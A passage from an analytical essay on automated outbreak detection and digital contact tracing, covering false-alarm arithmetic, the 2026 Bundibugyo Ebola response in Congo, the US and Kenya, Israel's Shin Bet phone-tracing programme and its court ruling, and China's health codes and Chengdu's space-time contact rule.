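Neither WHO's weekly counts nor BEACON's account of the 2026 outbreak gives a false-alarm rate for the software, but the rate would have to be very low. A model that wrongly passed 1% of the items from the week of 10 August would leave analysts with about 6,300 false leads, and one that wrongly passed 0.1% would leave about 630. To limit false leads to 20, the number of signals WHO's analysts actually categorised, the model could wrongly pass no more than 0.003%. A small test cannot establish a rate that low, because a model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 irrelevant articles could plausibly have a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 1,900 false leads a week.

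But an analyst can dismiss a false lead at this stage in a minute or two, while missing a cluster of deaths may delay the response by weeks. In the threshold model described earlier, C is tiny and B is large, so analysts should open an article on very slight suspicion. The same error rate would be intolerable in a system that issued quarantine orders.

Older tools that use case counts instead of text have the same trouble with scoring. The best known in Europe is the Farrington algorithm, a statistical rule devised by British researchers. It uses counts of a disease from the same time of year in earlier years to calculate the highest count that chance would plausibly produce this week, and raises an alarm if the actual count is higher. If an agency sets the limit so that chance alone exceeds it in 0.5% of weeks, and monitors 1,000 combinations of disease and district, it will get about five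 false alarms a week when there are no outbreaks.

The *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on outbreak detection (TG-Outbreaks)* (2023), by a joint group of WHO and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that neighbouring countries adopted this algorithm with no public benchmark to assess it. Developers more often test such tools on artificial data in which experts have planted outbreaks that may not resemble real ones. The group wrote software to score different kinds of algorithm on a common basis.

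Simple accuracy is not a useful score. If each of the 20 signals categorised in the week of 10 August came from one article, a program that rejected every article would have been about 99.997% accurate. A useful benchmark has to count the outbreaks found, the false alarms raised and the days gained, and its designers have to decide how many false alarms each day gained is worth. This is a value judgement, like the choice of B and C, so two agencies can reasonably rank the same tools differently.

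Tools also tend to perform best on diseases with long records. Mendes and colleagues describe a Korean study in which neural networks predicted chickenpox and scarlet fever 20% to 26% better than an older method, but did less well on malaria, which had too few cases to learn from. The virus that caused the 2026 Ebola epidemic had produced only two known outbreaks before then.

Somebody must also confirm or rule out each alarm, and quite often nobody does. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) lists four signals that BEACON reported in March and April 2026 from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and its neighbours. One was a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu on 9 March, for which the authorities never published a laboratory result. The next day, BEACON reported that a patient in Kasaï had died after vomiting blood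 and that others in the village had similar symptoms; an Ebola test was reportedly negative. In Burundi, 35 people fell ill and five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. South Sudan had three suspected cases, and the first tests were negative.

Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of the four were part of the coming epidemic, and Kasaï is a long way from where it started. They point out that the region often has clusters of illness that nobody ever diagnoses. A benchmark would have to label each of the four as a true or false alarm, but no one has the information to do that.

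### Ituri, March to May 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with many deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the DRC's Ituri province. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). The first Ebola tests were negative. The provincial laboratory's rapid test detects only the common Zaire species of the virus, and this was Bundibugyo, a rarer species with no approved vaccine or treatment. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the species on 15 May, and two days later WHO declared an international emergency.

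By then the virus had been spreading for some time. In May, officials spoke of a four-week delay, according to Insurance Journal's *Ebola’s Silent Spread in Congo Exposes Surveillance Gaps* (2026). Researchers later traced 139 virus genomes to a common ancestor in early to mid-March, so the virus had probably been circulating for seven to nine weeks before the alert. WHO has compared this with the two earlier outbreaks of the same virus.

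| Outbreak | Unrecognised spread before the alert | From alert to laboratory confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2007 | No estimate | 119 days from the first alert, 24 from the second |
| DRC (Isiro), 2012 | At least 35 days | 14 days |
| DRC (Ituri), 2026 | About 7 to 9 weeks | 10 days |

Laboratories have become faster, but noticing outbreaks has not. This seems at odds with the most striking figure for automated detection. ICT&health's introduction to its interview with Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. How impressive that is depends on the starting point. If the count starts when a report of illness first appears, two days is plausible, and the improvement is real but covers only the last part of the delay. If it starts when the first patient falls ill, detecting the Ituri outbreak took at least 25 times as long as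 the claimed two days.

EIOS was widely available at the time. According to Koua, it was used in 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African Region, and analysts now use it daily in the DRC to look for new signals in affected and unaffected provinces. In its comparison of the three outbreaks, WHO does not credit EIOS or any other software with the alert of 5 May. An earlier signal might not have been enough. If EIOS had flagged Mongbwalu in April and a team had taken samples to the provincial laboratory, the rapid test would still have been negative, and the signal might have joined BEACON's four. WHO recommends that a negative result for one species quickly trigger tests for the others, a rule that laboratories can follow without AI.

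Many critics also blame the late detection on the United States' dismantling of its aid agency, USAID, before the outbreak (Think Global Health, 2026). The argument is plausible because clinics and laboratories supply the data that the software depends on, but we can't know whether the outbreak would have been detected sooner with the funding in place. Uganda took more than three months to identify the virus in 2007, long before the cuts.

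Most of the software in use since May has been for ordinary record-keeping. Health workers list contacts and record follow-up visits on tablets and phones, and laboratories enter results in a shared database, so that national teams see new cases the same day. Confirmed cases have still risen, from 1,094 on 22 June to 5,021 on 16 August and 12,550 on 2 December, with 6,209 deaths by that last date, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In the eight weeks before 2 December, teams followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, lack of transport, poor phone coverage, and people's fear and displacement.

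### The American entry ban

On 18 May, three days after the laboratory result, the US government barred entry to non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Four days later it extended the ban to permanent residents, although WHO opposes such bans. Northeastern Global News' *Is the Ebola quarantine in the US legal?* explains that citizens could still come home through designated airports after extra health screening.

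The case for strict measures is serious. The disease kills about half of confirmed patients, its incubation period can last three weeks, and in May nobody knew how large the outbreak was. Wendy Parmet, a health law professor at Northeastern, called the idea of stopping Ebola with temperature checks at a crowded Atlanta airport "a little bit laughable". If border screening fails, keeping people out altogether looks like the safe option.

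But the ban did not follow the risk of infection. On 17 May the DRC had about 350 suspected cases, nearly all in the north-east, in a country of more than 100 million people, so very few travellers were likely to be infected. An American nurse and a Congolese nurse who left the same clinic on the same day had the same chance of carrying the virus, but only the American could enter, after a health check. If the check was adequate, it was a less restrictive alternative to the ban. If it was inadequate, the ban left a gap where the risk was greatest, since aid workers are more likely than most travellers to have met a patient. San Francisco's cordon had the same flaw when it ran behind the white-owned houses on Stockton Street and left them out.

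A defender could reply that a state owes its own citizens entry and owes foreigners much less. That would explain the difference in treatment, but not why exclusion was necessary or why the government next decided to keep out Americans who caught Ebola.

"We cannot and will not allow any cases of Ebola to enter," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said of the United States on 27 May. NPR's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms* (2026) reported that the government sent infected Americans to Europe for treatment instead. These patients were not false positives, and hardly anyone disputes that they should have been isolated, but there was disagreement about where. Jennifer Nuzzo, who runs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, called the refusal stunning because the country has publicly funded units built for such patients. The record from 2014 supports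 her. Two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola that year from a patient in an ordinary hospital, while specialist units in Atlanta and Omaha treated several patients without any staff becoming infected.

### The quarantine site in Kenya

The US government planned a quarantine facility in Kenya for Americans who had been exposed to Ebola but were not known to be infected. According to DW, it was to have 50 beds on Laikipia Air Base, about 125 miles north of Nairobi. Kenya had no Ebola cases, but the plan made some practical sense because a base a short flight from Congo could receive an exposed worker sooner than a hospital in Nebraska could. The United States also pledged $13.5 million for Kenya's Ebola preparations, and President William Ruto defended the site as part of a partnership.

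The Kenyan government had not told the public that it was discussing the project. The Law Society of Kenya and the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, went to court separately, and on 29 May a judge suspended the plan, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The two groups argued that Kenya's health system was too fragile to take the risk and that the secrecy prevented anyone from checking the safety measures. On 1 June hundreds of people demonstrated in the nearby town of Nanyuki, and two people died. The next day the court extended the suspension by three weeks and ordered the government to disclose its agreement with Washington, according to Reuters' *Protests over US Ebola site in Kenya kill two, court keeps block* (2026). JURIST's *Kenya court lengthens suspension of US Ebola center after deadly protests* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that the terms were unclear and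 wanted more information before considering the merits.

The dispute continued after the order. Legalbrief's *Kenya judge stands firm in US Ebola facility dispute* (2026) reports that by the end of June the court had found the health minister, Aden Duale, in contempt and made him apologise. In July the American charity Samaritan's Purse announced that seven of its American staff from Congo, none with symptoms, were spending 21 days in military tents in Kenya. The charity did not name the place, though local media had reported that the tents at Laikipia would house the facility. Morning Star's *Ebola quarantine centre for Americans up in Kenya despite court ban* (2026) quotes the Law Society's view that deliberately breaking the order would amount to "impunity and lawlessness". Kenya's health ministry and the US State Department did not respond to questions.

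The petitioners in the Kenyan dispute objected that two governments had moved a risk from a country with specialist units to one with no cases, without asking the people who would live beside the quarantine facility. The dispute was hardly about whether the Americans were infected. Siting a quarantine facility also exposes the people nearby to risk, and they have as much claim to a justification as the people inside.

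### What the software caused and what politicians chose

Little of this resulted from a detection tool. Without EIOS, four health workers would still have died in Mongbwalu, someone would have raised the alarm, and the laboratory in Kinshasa would have found the virus. The American ban applied to anyone who had been in one of three countries, without any model estimating each person's probability of infection. Border officers could enforce it by checking passports and asking a few questions.

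Any harm the tools did came from missing the outbreak. Several more weeks of warning could have kept the epidemic smaller, but the delay alone does not explain its size. In 2007, Uganda's first alert produced no result for three months, yet that outbreak ended with 149 reported cases in a rural district that people seldom left. WHO attributes the larger size of the 2026 epidemic to its setting, a busy mining area in a conflict zone with many road and river connections.

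The alert that did arrive was correct, so the people whom the United States shut out in May could not blame a system that had its facts wrong, as "A", the Israeli office worker, could. A better detector would have changed the date of the ban, and perhaps nothing else about it. Politicians decided to exempt citizens from the ban, to treat infected Americans abroad, and to negotiate the Kenyan site in private.

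But their choices may affect how well detection works next time. Parmet and the Georgetown law professor Lawrence Gostin warn that travel bans punish countries for being open about an outbreak. News scanning offers some protection, since a local reporter can describe a cluster of deaths that a ministry is reluctant to report. But WHO still has to ask that ministry to verify the report, and a government that expects a ban has a reason to answer slowly. Parmet adds that foreign health workers, who are among the people who would notice further unexplained deaths, hesitate to go to an outbreak if they may not be allowed home.

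Lipsitch suggested at the National Academies workshop that decisions made quickly in an emergency should carry an expiry date, because a response easily outlasts its usefulness. A government would then have to justify a ban again once it knew more. In Ituri, this would have helped both sides of the argument, because by August the outbreak was far larger than anyone had known in May and there was much better evidence about where the cases were.

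## Israel's phone-location tracing

Israel's phone-location tracing had expiry dates of the kind Lipsitch recommends, but they did little to limit it. In March 2020 the government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace the contacts of COVID-19 patients. In April the Supreme Court ruled in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) that the government needed a law from the Knesset, the parliament, to continue. The programme lapsed in June, when there were few cases, and resumed on 1 July as cases rose again. On 20 July the Knesset passed a six-month law that let the government authorise the Shin Bet for no more than 21 days at a time. By the following February the government had issued twelve consecutive authorisations. The law had also stayed in force beyond six months, because the Knesset had dissolved and a constitutional rule extends laws that would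 lapse around an election.

The Shin Bet's methods are secret, but as far as outsiders can tell, the software applied a fixed rule to phone records and did not learn from past cases. Much of what the public knows comes from the State Comptroller's audits and the Supreme Court of Israel's judgment in *ACRI v. Knesset* (2021), which four rights groups brought against the programme.

### From a match to a binding order

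A quarantine order began with another person's positive test. If the country had recorded more than 200 new cases that day or the day before, the Health Ministry could pass the patient's details to the Shin Bet, which searched its database for phones that met the rule of two metres and 15 minutes. For each match, it returned the person's full name, identity card number, phone number and date of birth, along with the date, time and place of the last exposure, according to the Library of Congress (2020) account of the government's March 2020 decision. The ministry never had direct access to the Shin Bet's database, as *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) explains, and received the list of people without the records used to identify them.

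The ministry texted the people on the list that they had been in close contact with a patient, whom it did not name. Separate public health orders, not the text, required such contacts to stay at home. Once the ministry had sent the text, the police could fine recipients who went out, although the law barred the Shin Bet from enforcement.

A recipient who thought the text was wrong could appeal to the ministry. The law required an answer within 24 hours, with reasons if the ministry refused, and the person had to stay in quarantine until it came. Ministry staff handled the appeals and asked the Shin Bet to recheck only exceptional ones.

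### What a phone's position leaves out

Justice Isaac Amit, one of the seven judges in *ACRI v. Knesset*, attributed most of the mistaken orders to the limits of location data as opposed to proximity data. Proximity data come from a signal that passes between two phones, as in the Bluetooth apps that many other countries used. Location data record where each phone was, and a computer later calculates the distance between phones.

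If the recorded positions of two phones are each typically off by 10 metres, the calculated distance between them is typically off by about 14 metres (10 × √2, if the errors are independent). A system that accepted only phones with a calculated distance under two metres would therefore miss most real contacts. To find them, it has to accept phones that appear to be much farther apart, and a circle with a radius of 14 metres covers 49 times the area of one with a radius of two. The Shin Bet has never explained how it dealt with this, but any solution has to trade missed contacts against neighbours wrongly included.

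More precise location data would solve only part of the problem. Two map coordinates cannot distinguish a patient from the neighbours upstairs, and even a system that measured height would not detect a wall between neighbours. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez wrote that for some of the people the system had flagged, a wall was "all the difference in the world". She also pointed out that interviewers exclude these people, because a patient asked about an evening at home does not name the family next door.

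Cahane cites complaints from people who were identified as contacts after only talking with a patient on the phone. He suggests call records as a possible cause, since the law let the Shin Bet process these (the numbers and the time, but not the content) as well as locations. This would also fit the WhatsApp chat that probably sent "A" into quarantine. If anything, a call is evidence that two people were apart, since people seldom phone someone in the same room.

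### How many orders were wrong

The first widely reported figure came from Ayelet Grinbaum, a Health Ministry official who spoke to a Knesset committee that summer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*, she said that 70,949 people had received a text in the first week after the programme resumed in July 2020. About a third of them appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those, or close to 12,000 people. That is 17% of everyone who received a text, which suggests that officials calculated their acknowledged error rate of around 16% the same way. The 17% counts only successful appeals, and nobody had checked the matches of the roughly 47,000 people who did not appeal.

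Amit's opinion gives the figures for a much longer period, from 1 July to 2 December.

| Period in 2020 | Texts sent | Recipients who appealed | Appeals accepted | Accepted appeals as a share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of July | 70,949 | About a third | 54% | 17% |
| 1 July–2 December | 878,048 | 66% | 60% | 39.5% |

The apparent error rate more than doubled mainly because the share of recipients who appealed doubled. The ministry accepted appeals at nearly the same rate in both periods. An error rate calculated this way rises whenever more people learn that they can appeal, even if the matching is no worse.

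The ministry's decisions on appeals are also an imperfect guide to who was really exposed. In July and August it accepted about 62% of appeals, rejected about 13% and closed the rest for other reasons, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*. People who had spent the evening in question alone at home had more reason to appeal than those who remembered a crowded bus, so the 62% can't be applied to people who didn't appeal. Some of the successful appeals may also have been unjustified, since people who needed to get back to work had a motive to deny a real exposure. One check would be to count how many of the people the ministry released later tested positive, but Amit's opinion does not include such a count.

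The best-known figure is Amit's estimate that about 400,000 people had entered quarantine without justification. He started with the 346,831 appeals that the ministry had accepted. Another 297,965 people who received quarantine messages had not appealed, and he supposed that some of them had not known how to, or had tried and failed. If a fifth of their appeals would have succeeded, that adds 59,593 people, which he rounded down to "more than 50,000". The estimate would be 347,000 if everyone who did not appeal had really been exposed, and 525,000 if their appeals would have succeeded as often as everyone else's. If one in five of the accepted appeals was unjustified, the 347,000 falls to about 277,000. The total is therefore very probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the 400,000 figure depends on a guess about people who did not appeal and were not surveyed.

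Amit also estimated that these people lost 1.2 to 1.6 million days to quarantine, assuming that each spent three or four days there before release. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* quotes him at the January 2021 hearing as calling the lower figure "workdays lost to the economy". In his written opinion, he was more careful and put the lost workdays in the hundreds of thousands. His estimate of days in quarantine may be too low, because those who never appealed would have served the full term.

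### How many of those confined were infected

All of these figures concern people who were never exposed. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*, by Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, uses the ministry's reports to the Knesset to examine how many of the others had caught the virus. From July to early September 2020 the ministry sent 486,622 people into quarantine on the Shin Bet's data alone, 226,027 on interviews alone and 69,620 on both. In the same period the tool alone identified 25,432 confirmed patients. If all of them were among the 486,622, then 5.2% of that group had a confirmed infection.

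The true share could be higher, because only 20.7% of text recipients had taken a test, and many infected people have no symptoms and would not have sought one. If one in twenty of the untested was infected, the share would be about 9%. If the untested were infected as often as the tested, it would be about 25%, but this is unlikely, since people who feel ill are the most likely to get tested.

It could also be lower, because the ministry later changed how it counted. In October it told the Knesset committee that the tool alone had found about 25% of all patients. After it revised its method of matching records, the share for the weeks from 8 October was about 10.6%, and fell to 6.2% by early December. Amit concluded that the ministry had apparently been presenting wrong figures for months. The summer's 25,432 patients were 26% of all new cases, so that count probably came from the old method.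 If the old method inflated the summer count as much as it inflated October's figure, only about 2% of the people quarantined because of the tool alone had a confirmed infection.

If we take the 5% and the successful appeals at face value, then of every 100 people the tool sent into quarantine, roughly 40 had never been exposed, 55 may have been exposed but had no confirmed infection, and 5 had a confirmed infection. Even if the Shin Bet had been able to account for every wall and ceiling and had removed the 40, only about 5 of the remaining 60 would have had a confirmed infection. Better location data would have spared many people from quarantine, but most of those still quarantined would have been uninfected, because most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient do not catch the virus.

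Israel's State Comptroller compared the tool with interviews and found that about 24% of the contacts whom patients named to interviewers tested positive, against 3.5% of the tool's contacts. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz make a similar comparison with the ministry's data and conclude that the tool's error level was much higher. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the two methods found different kinds of contact. Interviews found mostly relatives, who share a home with the patient and often catch the virus, while the tool found many people who had briefly been near a stranger. The ministry told the auditors that the tool's share was 7.3% after it removed relatives and duplicates. A person who sat near a patient in a café was exposed, so quarantining that person is not an identification error, even if it rarely prevents infection.

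Press reports made the tool look far better than the Comptroller's audit did. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) reported that the Shin Bet had detected 394,701 "corona patients" and the interviewers 132,762. These must have been contacts, because the Comptroller's chapter on interviews records that by 25 August the ministry had opened investigations of only 106,888 patients since the start of the pandemic. The same chapter reports that the tool found three times as many people as interviews did in July and August, but those were people who had been near a patient. The Comptroller's chapter on the Shin Bet counts 499,577 contacts up to 3 August, of whom 17,719 were confirmed patients.

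According to the same chapter, the ministry sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, but the service examined the contacts of only 43,250. The tool produced no contacts for the other 30%, probably in part because the ministry had the wrong phone number. Anyone those patients exposed was a potential false negative, and the programme's critics mention these people much less often than those it wrongly confined.

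### The case for the tool

The government's main argument was speed. It told the Supreme Court that three to seven hours passed between a positive result and the start of an interview, and that the interview could take another four to twelve. Interviews required patients to be willing to talk and to remember two weeks of movements; phone tracing required neither. According to Brookings, the authorities also argued that patients cannot name the strangers on a bus or at a synagogue service, and that about half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis had no smartphone on which to install a voluntary app.

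In the summer of 2020 the interviewers were much slower than the government later told the Court. The Comptroller's staff examined 76 interviews from the Jerusalem district in June and July and found that about 64% had begun four days or more after the positive result. Interviews are most useful if contacts are in quarantine within 24 to 48 hours. Patients in 22 of the 76 interviews reported only relatives or no contacts. Israel had one interviewer for every 9,000 residents in September, compared with one for every 4,000 in Germany and one for every 2,200 in England. Patients named 3.4 contacts on average to the ministry's interviewers, while the Shin Bet found more than 11 for each patient it examined.

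In July and August, only about 7% of contacts appeared in both the phone-tracing and interview data. This supports the government's claim that the tool complemented the interviews, and even the ministry's revised figures include some patients whom only the tool had found.

In early December 2020 the ministry estimated that the tool had prevented 43,529 infections, 947 severe cases and 366 deaths. It started from the 43,572 patients whom the tool alone had found, and assumed that each would otherwise have infected half a person on average, who would in turn have infected half a person, and so on for ten generations. The arithmetic can be reconstructed:

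43,572 × (0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5¹⁰) = 43,572 × 0.999 = 43,529

So the ministry was in effect crediting the tool with one prevented infection for each patient it found. The result depends heavily on the 0.5. With 0.3 the total would be about 18,700, and with 0.7 about 98,800. The ministry also assumed that the patients obeyed the text and would otherwise have carried on as usual, although some would have stayed at home once they felt ill.

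Under the ministry's assumptions and the summer's figures, preventing one infection meant confining about 18 people with no confirmed infection. At the ministry's ratio of deaths to infections, preventing one death meant confining about 2,200 such people, many for a few days and others for up to two weeks. Someone who cares mainly about deaths could reasonably accept that, provided no less harmful method would have found the same patients.

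### Whether interviews could have replaced it

Critics thought that interviews could have found many of these patients. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz calculate that, since the start of the pandemic, the tool alone had found 30.9% of patients and interviews alone 31.2%, although interviews sent far fewer people into quarantine. They also argue that the tool cannot have been the reason for Israel's success in the first wave, because the second wave forced a national lockdown in September while the tool was running. This argument is weaker, since nobody knows how large the second wave would have been without the tool.

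The judges suspected that reliance on the tool had held back the alternatives. Amit wrote that it might explain why there were so few interviewers in the first months, a number he called "ridiculous". The government later increased the number from about 1,000 to about 3,000. In October it told the Court that it planned to add 900 more, but it never did, and its lawyers could not explain why. The voluntary app had about a million installations, short of its target of 1.68 million. Barak-Erez called its failure a self-fulfilling prophecy in one sense, since people had little reason to install an app when the state was already tracking their phones by a more powerful method.

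The government's estimate is hard to use as a defence of the programme because the tool saved the most lives when there were few interviewers, and there may have been few interviewers because the government had the tool. But a government facing a sudden surge cannot train 3,000 interviewers immediately, so the government's argument is good for at least the first few weeks.

Phone tracing added less as the interviews improved. The State Comptroller of Israel (2021) reported that between November 2020 and April 2021, interviews began on average 5 to 12 hours after a positive result. From October to early December, the share of patients whom the tool alone found fell from 10.6% to 6.2%, while the number of texts per patient rose from about two to about four. The share of text recipients who turned out to be infected and whom nobody else had found dropped from roughly 5% to 1.5% if the ministry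 sent the Shin Bet every patient's details. Each quarantine order therefore brought less benefit, while the harm to each person confined stayed the same. According to Amit, some people had also started leaving their phones at home, which would have made the tool miss more contacts.

By then the Shin Bet itself wanted to trace fewer people. In December its deputy head proposed that the service should eventually trace the contacts only of patients who refused an interview or named implausibly few contacts. At 3,000 new cases a day, it would also trace the contacts of patients whom interviewers had not reached within a day, and it would do so for all patients only above 4,000. The Privacy Protection Authority, a unit of the Justice Ministry, had recommended a narrower programme since October, but the government kept tracing the contacts of all patients.

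### The contractor and his former partner

In January 2021 All Israel News, a small news site, reported that police had arrested an outside contractor of the Health Ministry on suspicion of sending his former partner into quarantine four times over several months. She had received official texts saying that she had been near a patient and had to isolate for 14 days. The police suspected him of abuse of power, fraud and violation of privacy. The ministry became suspicious only after she appealed repeatedly.

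If the accusation is true, she was never exposed, and the fault had nothing to do with walls or satellites. The fraud could work because a genuine text would also have given her no evidence she could check. Like "A", she knew only that the ministry said she had been near someone.

Most of the programme's safeguards were in the Shin Bet. Israel's State Comptroller found that only a few dozen of the agency's staff saw the ministry's data, and that the agency kept the data on separate servers, deleted them after 7 days (later 14), and ran random quality checks. The agency still broke its own rules in four incidents, in ways that could affect privacy. These precautions would not have stopped somebody at the ministry from sending a false text, as the contractor apparently did.

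In the same article, the leader of a Messianic congregation said that he, too, had received four wrong orders, some for times when he was at home alone. The ministry rejected his appeals. His account is unconfirmed, but some of the 13% of appeals the ministry rejected may also have involved mistaken orders.

### The ruling of 1 March 2021

The Supreme Court left the law in place but restricted its use. The vote was six to one, according to Israel's Mission in Geneva's *The legality of using surveillance technology*. From 14 March the government could use the tool only for patients who did not cooperate with an interviewer or who reported no contacts, and it had to publish criteria for doing so. The ruling ended the mass programme but not all use of the tool, so the headline of NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) overstates the result.

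Esther Hayut, the Court's president, wrote the main opinion. She accepted that the Knesset had built real limits into the law, but faulted how the government applied it. The government had never decided what number of cases, or what level of usefulness, would make it stop the tracing. The ministry had reported the tool's effectiveness in absolute numbers in some documents and in percentages in others, which made any trend hard to see. Since July the number of interviewers had tripled and about 3.6 million residents had received a vaccine, yet the twelfth authorisation was as broad as the first. The legal scholar Tamar Hostovsky Brandes, in Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), takes this as evidence that such safeguards are weak in practice. The law's expiry dates required the government to renew its decision, and it did so without really reconsidering it.

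Justice Noam Solberg would have dismissed the petition. He thought that thousands of interviewers were more likely to leak private information than a handful of professionals running a machine, and that phone companies and Google already held much of the same data. He also objected to tracing only patients who refused to cooperate, arguing that this would make the tool look like a punishment, whereas tracing every patient was impersonal. The contractor's case supports his distrust of people with access to private data, but it weakens his argument for the machine, because people at the ministry still had to turn its output into orders.

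Hayut treated the case mainly as one about privacy. The petitioners had also invoked the right to liberty, because the programme could send someone home for up to two weeks without explanation. The Knesset answered that the duty to quarantine came from other orders, which the petition had not challenged, and Hayut agreed. The Court therefore considered mistaken confinement mostly as a sign that the tool was inefficient, and as one of the harms that Amit weighed against its benefits. It never had to decide whether a match between two phones is good enough evidence to confine a person.

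The restriction reduced the number of such matches but did not make them more accurate. After 14 March, if a patient refused to talk to an interviewer, the Shin Bet could still search for phones near the patient's, and a neighbour on the floor above could still receive the same text.

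## China's health codes

In China, a quarantine order appeared on a person's phone as a coloured QR code, called a health code, inside WeChat or Alipay, the messaging and payment apps that people in Chinese cities already used every day. Guards at shops, offices, stations and housing compounds asked to see the code. Israel sent its quarantine orders by text and relied on the police to catch people who went out anyway.

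Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* traces China's health codes to February 2020, when officials in a district of Hangzhou asked engineers from Alibaba and other firms for help. The engineers had a three-colour code working within two days, first for the staff of local technology firms and soon for the whole city. In Shenzhen, Tencent adapted the software that controlled entry to its headquarters. Both cities wanted the codes so that people could return to work. Without a way to tell residents apart, they could only have kept everyone in or let everyone out. Most people seem to have accepted the codes at first. A think-tank researcher's survey of nearly 6,000 Chinese citizens, posted that September, found that more than 90% had high confidence in the system.

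### What the colours meant and where they came from

In Thornton's account of the general rules, green meant free movement, yellow meant a week of quarantine at home, and red meant two weeks of compulsory quarantine. People with yellow or red codes also needed a series of negative tests to return to green. Officials gave red codes to both infected people and their close contacts, so the same colour could mean isolation or quarantine.

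No law clearly obliged anyone to install a code, but people needed a green one to take a train, enter a mall or check in to a hotel. *Digital geographies of the bug* (Yu, Brady and Zhao, 2022) analysed 507 posts about the codes on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. One man wrote that his code had turned red on the day he flew from Lanzhou to Tianjin, and he could not find out why. No hotel in Tianjin would take him, and he spent the night on the street in the rain. Older people without smartphones could no longer use buses or the underground. Some carried a printout of a green code instead, and many places accepted it, although a printout stays green even if its owner's status changes.

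The colour of a user's code depended on several kinds of data. Users reported their symptoms and travel, and scanned a barcode at the door of each place they visited. Transport systems and phone masts supplied locations. Local governments added information such as the number of patients in a neighbourhood. Users could be penalised for reporting symptoms honestly. A man with chronic rhinitis told the app that he had a stuffy nose, received a red code and spent almost twenty days at home.

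Outsiders never learned exactly how the health codes turned personal data into a colour. Yu and colleagues suggest that a city could have trained a machine-learning classifier on the data, but they call their diagram of the process a guess. The rules that cities did publish used fixed thresholds.

Local governments could change the rules. Suzhou had Alibaba's engineers alter its code so that officials could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and withdraw the status when they liked. Many places refused to recognise each other's codes, and a worker from Hubei who was waiting to return to a job near Suzhou collected five in a single day. Thornton cites a Chinese news outlet that compared 98 jurisdictions in 2022 and could not find clear rules for what turned a code yellow.

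In November 2021 many cities added a "space-time" contact rule that flagged people whose phones had been in the same area as a patient's at the same time. China News Jingwei's *防疫新名词get!何为“时空伴随者”* (2021) and Caixin's *More Chinese Cities Adopt Broader 'Space-Time' Criteria* (2021) show how much the local versions differed.

| Place | What counted as a match | What a flagged person had to do |
|---|---|---|
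| Chongqing | Over 10 minutes in the same 800 by 800 metre square | Two tests at least 24 hours apart, then 14 days of watching for symptoms and avoiding outings |
| Jiayuguan | The same square and time | Home monitoring, with tests within 24 hours and on the third day |
| Changsha | Phones at the same mast, outdoors, for a set time such as 10 minutes | If the code turned yellow, three tests in seven days, then an application to the neighbourhood office |
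| Jiangsu province | No definition published | Two tests within three days, staying home until the result |

An official at the national disease-control centre told Caixin that the standards still needed to be unified. Until then, a person who walked past a patient could face restrictions for about three days in Jiayuguan but a week in Changsha.

### Chengdu, November 2021

On 3 November 2021 a patient with a fever tested positive in Chengdu, a city of more than 20 million people in the south-west. The authorities asked the phone companies for data from masts, satellites and Wi-Fi networks, and searched for every phone that, in the previous 14 days, had spent more than 10 minutes in the same 800 by 800 metre square as an infected person's phone. They called the owners space-time companions. *Epidemic history investigation*, by Li, Li and colleagues, reports that the first search found 82,000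 of them within four hours.

The square covers 640,000 square metres, about 51,000 times the area of a circle with Israel's two-metre radius. The authorities had confirmed only five cases when they announced the 82,000 companions, or about 16,400 per patient, compared with about 11 contacts per patient in Israel. According to Ma's *Police in China's Chengdu city use big data to trace potential contacts*, at least one of the two people also had to have spent more than 30 hours in Chengdu during the period. This condition can have excluded very few people, because if a patient lived in the city, it was met for everyone nearby.

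When a companion's code turned yellow, a text told them to go home at once and confirm receipt. Staff phoned those who did not reply, and then their families. According to Li and colleagues, medical workers tested companions at home twice in three days while neighbourhood staff helped with their shopping. If both tests were negative, the code went back to green. State television gave different advice in *何为时空伴随风险* (Xu, Zheng and Pan, 2021), telling people to go to a nearby test site without using public transport, and to avoid going out for 14 days even after two negative results.

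Israel's location data were too coarse for its rule, but in Chengdu the main problem was the rule itself. Yu and colleagues estimate that a phone mast can misplace a phone by up to about 100 metres, which matters much less in a square 800 metres wide. State television warned that a drifting signal could trigger a flag, but most flags were probably correct under the rule. The rule had very little to do with catching the virus, since it would flag someone working on the twentieth floor of an office tower while a patient ate lunch four streets away.

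Most companions were therefore false positives who had never been exposed, but they could not contest the flag as a mistake, because they really had been in the square. Tests cleared them instead, which was an advantage over the Israeli system because people did not need to know how to appeal to be released, and release normally took days instead of two weeks.

South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus in China* describes an open letter in which three experts from the West China College of Public Health objected to the new category. They wrote that it matched none of the types of contact in the national guidelines, wasted medical resources, frightened people and disrupted their lives. Li Menglei, a disease-control official in Henan province, defended the category in China Daily's *What are 'space-time contacts'?* (2021), saying that companions had a slightly lower risk than close contacts and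 a higher risk than the general public. The results from Chengdu support only his claim that companions had a higher risk than the general public.

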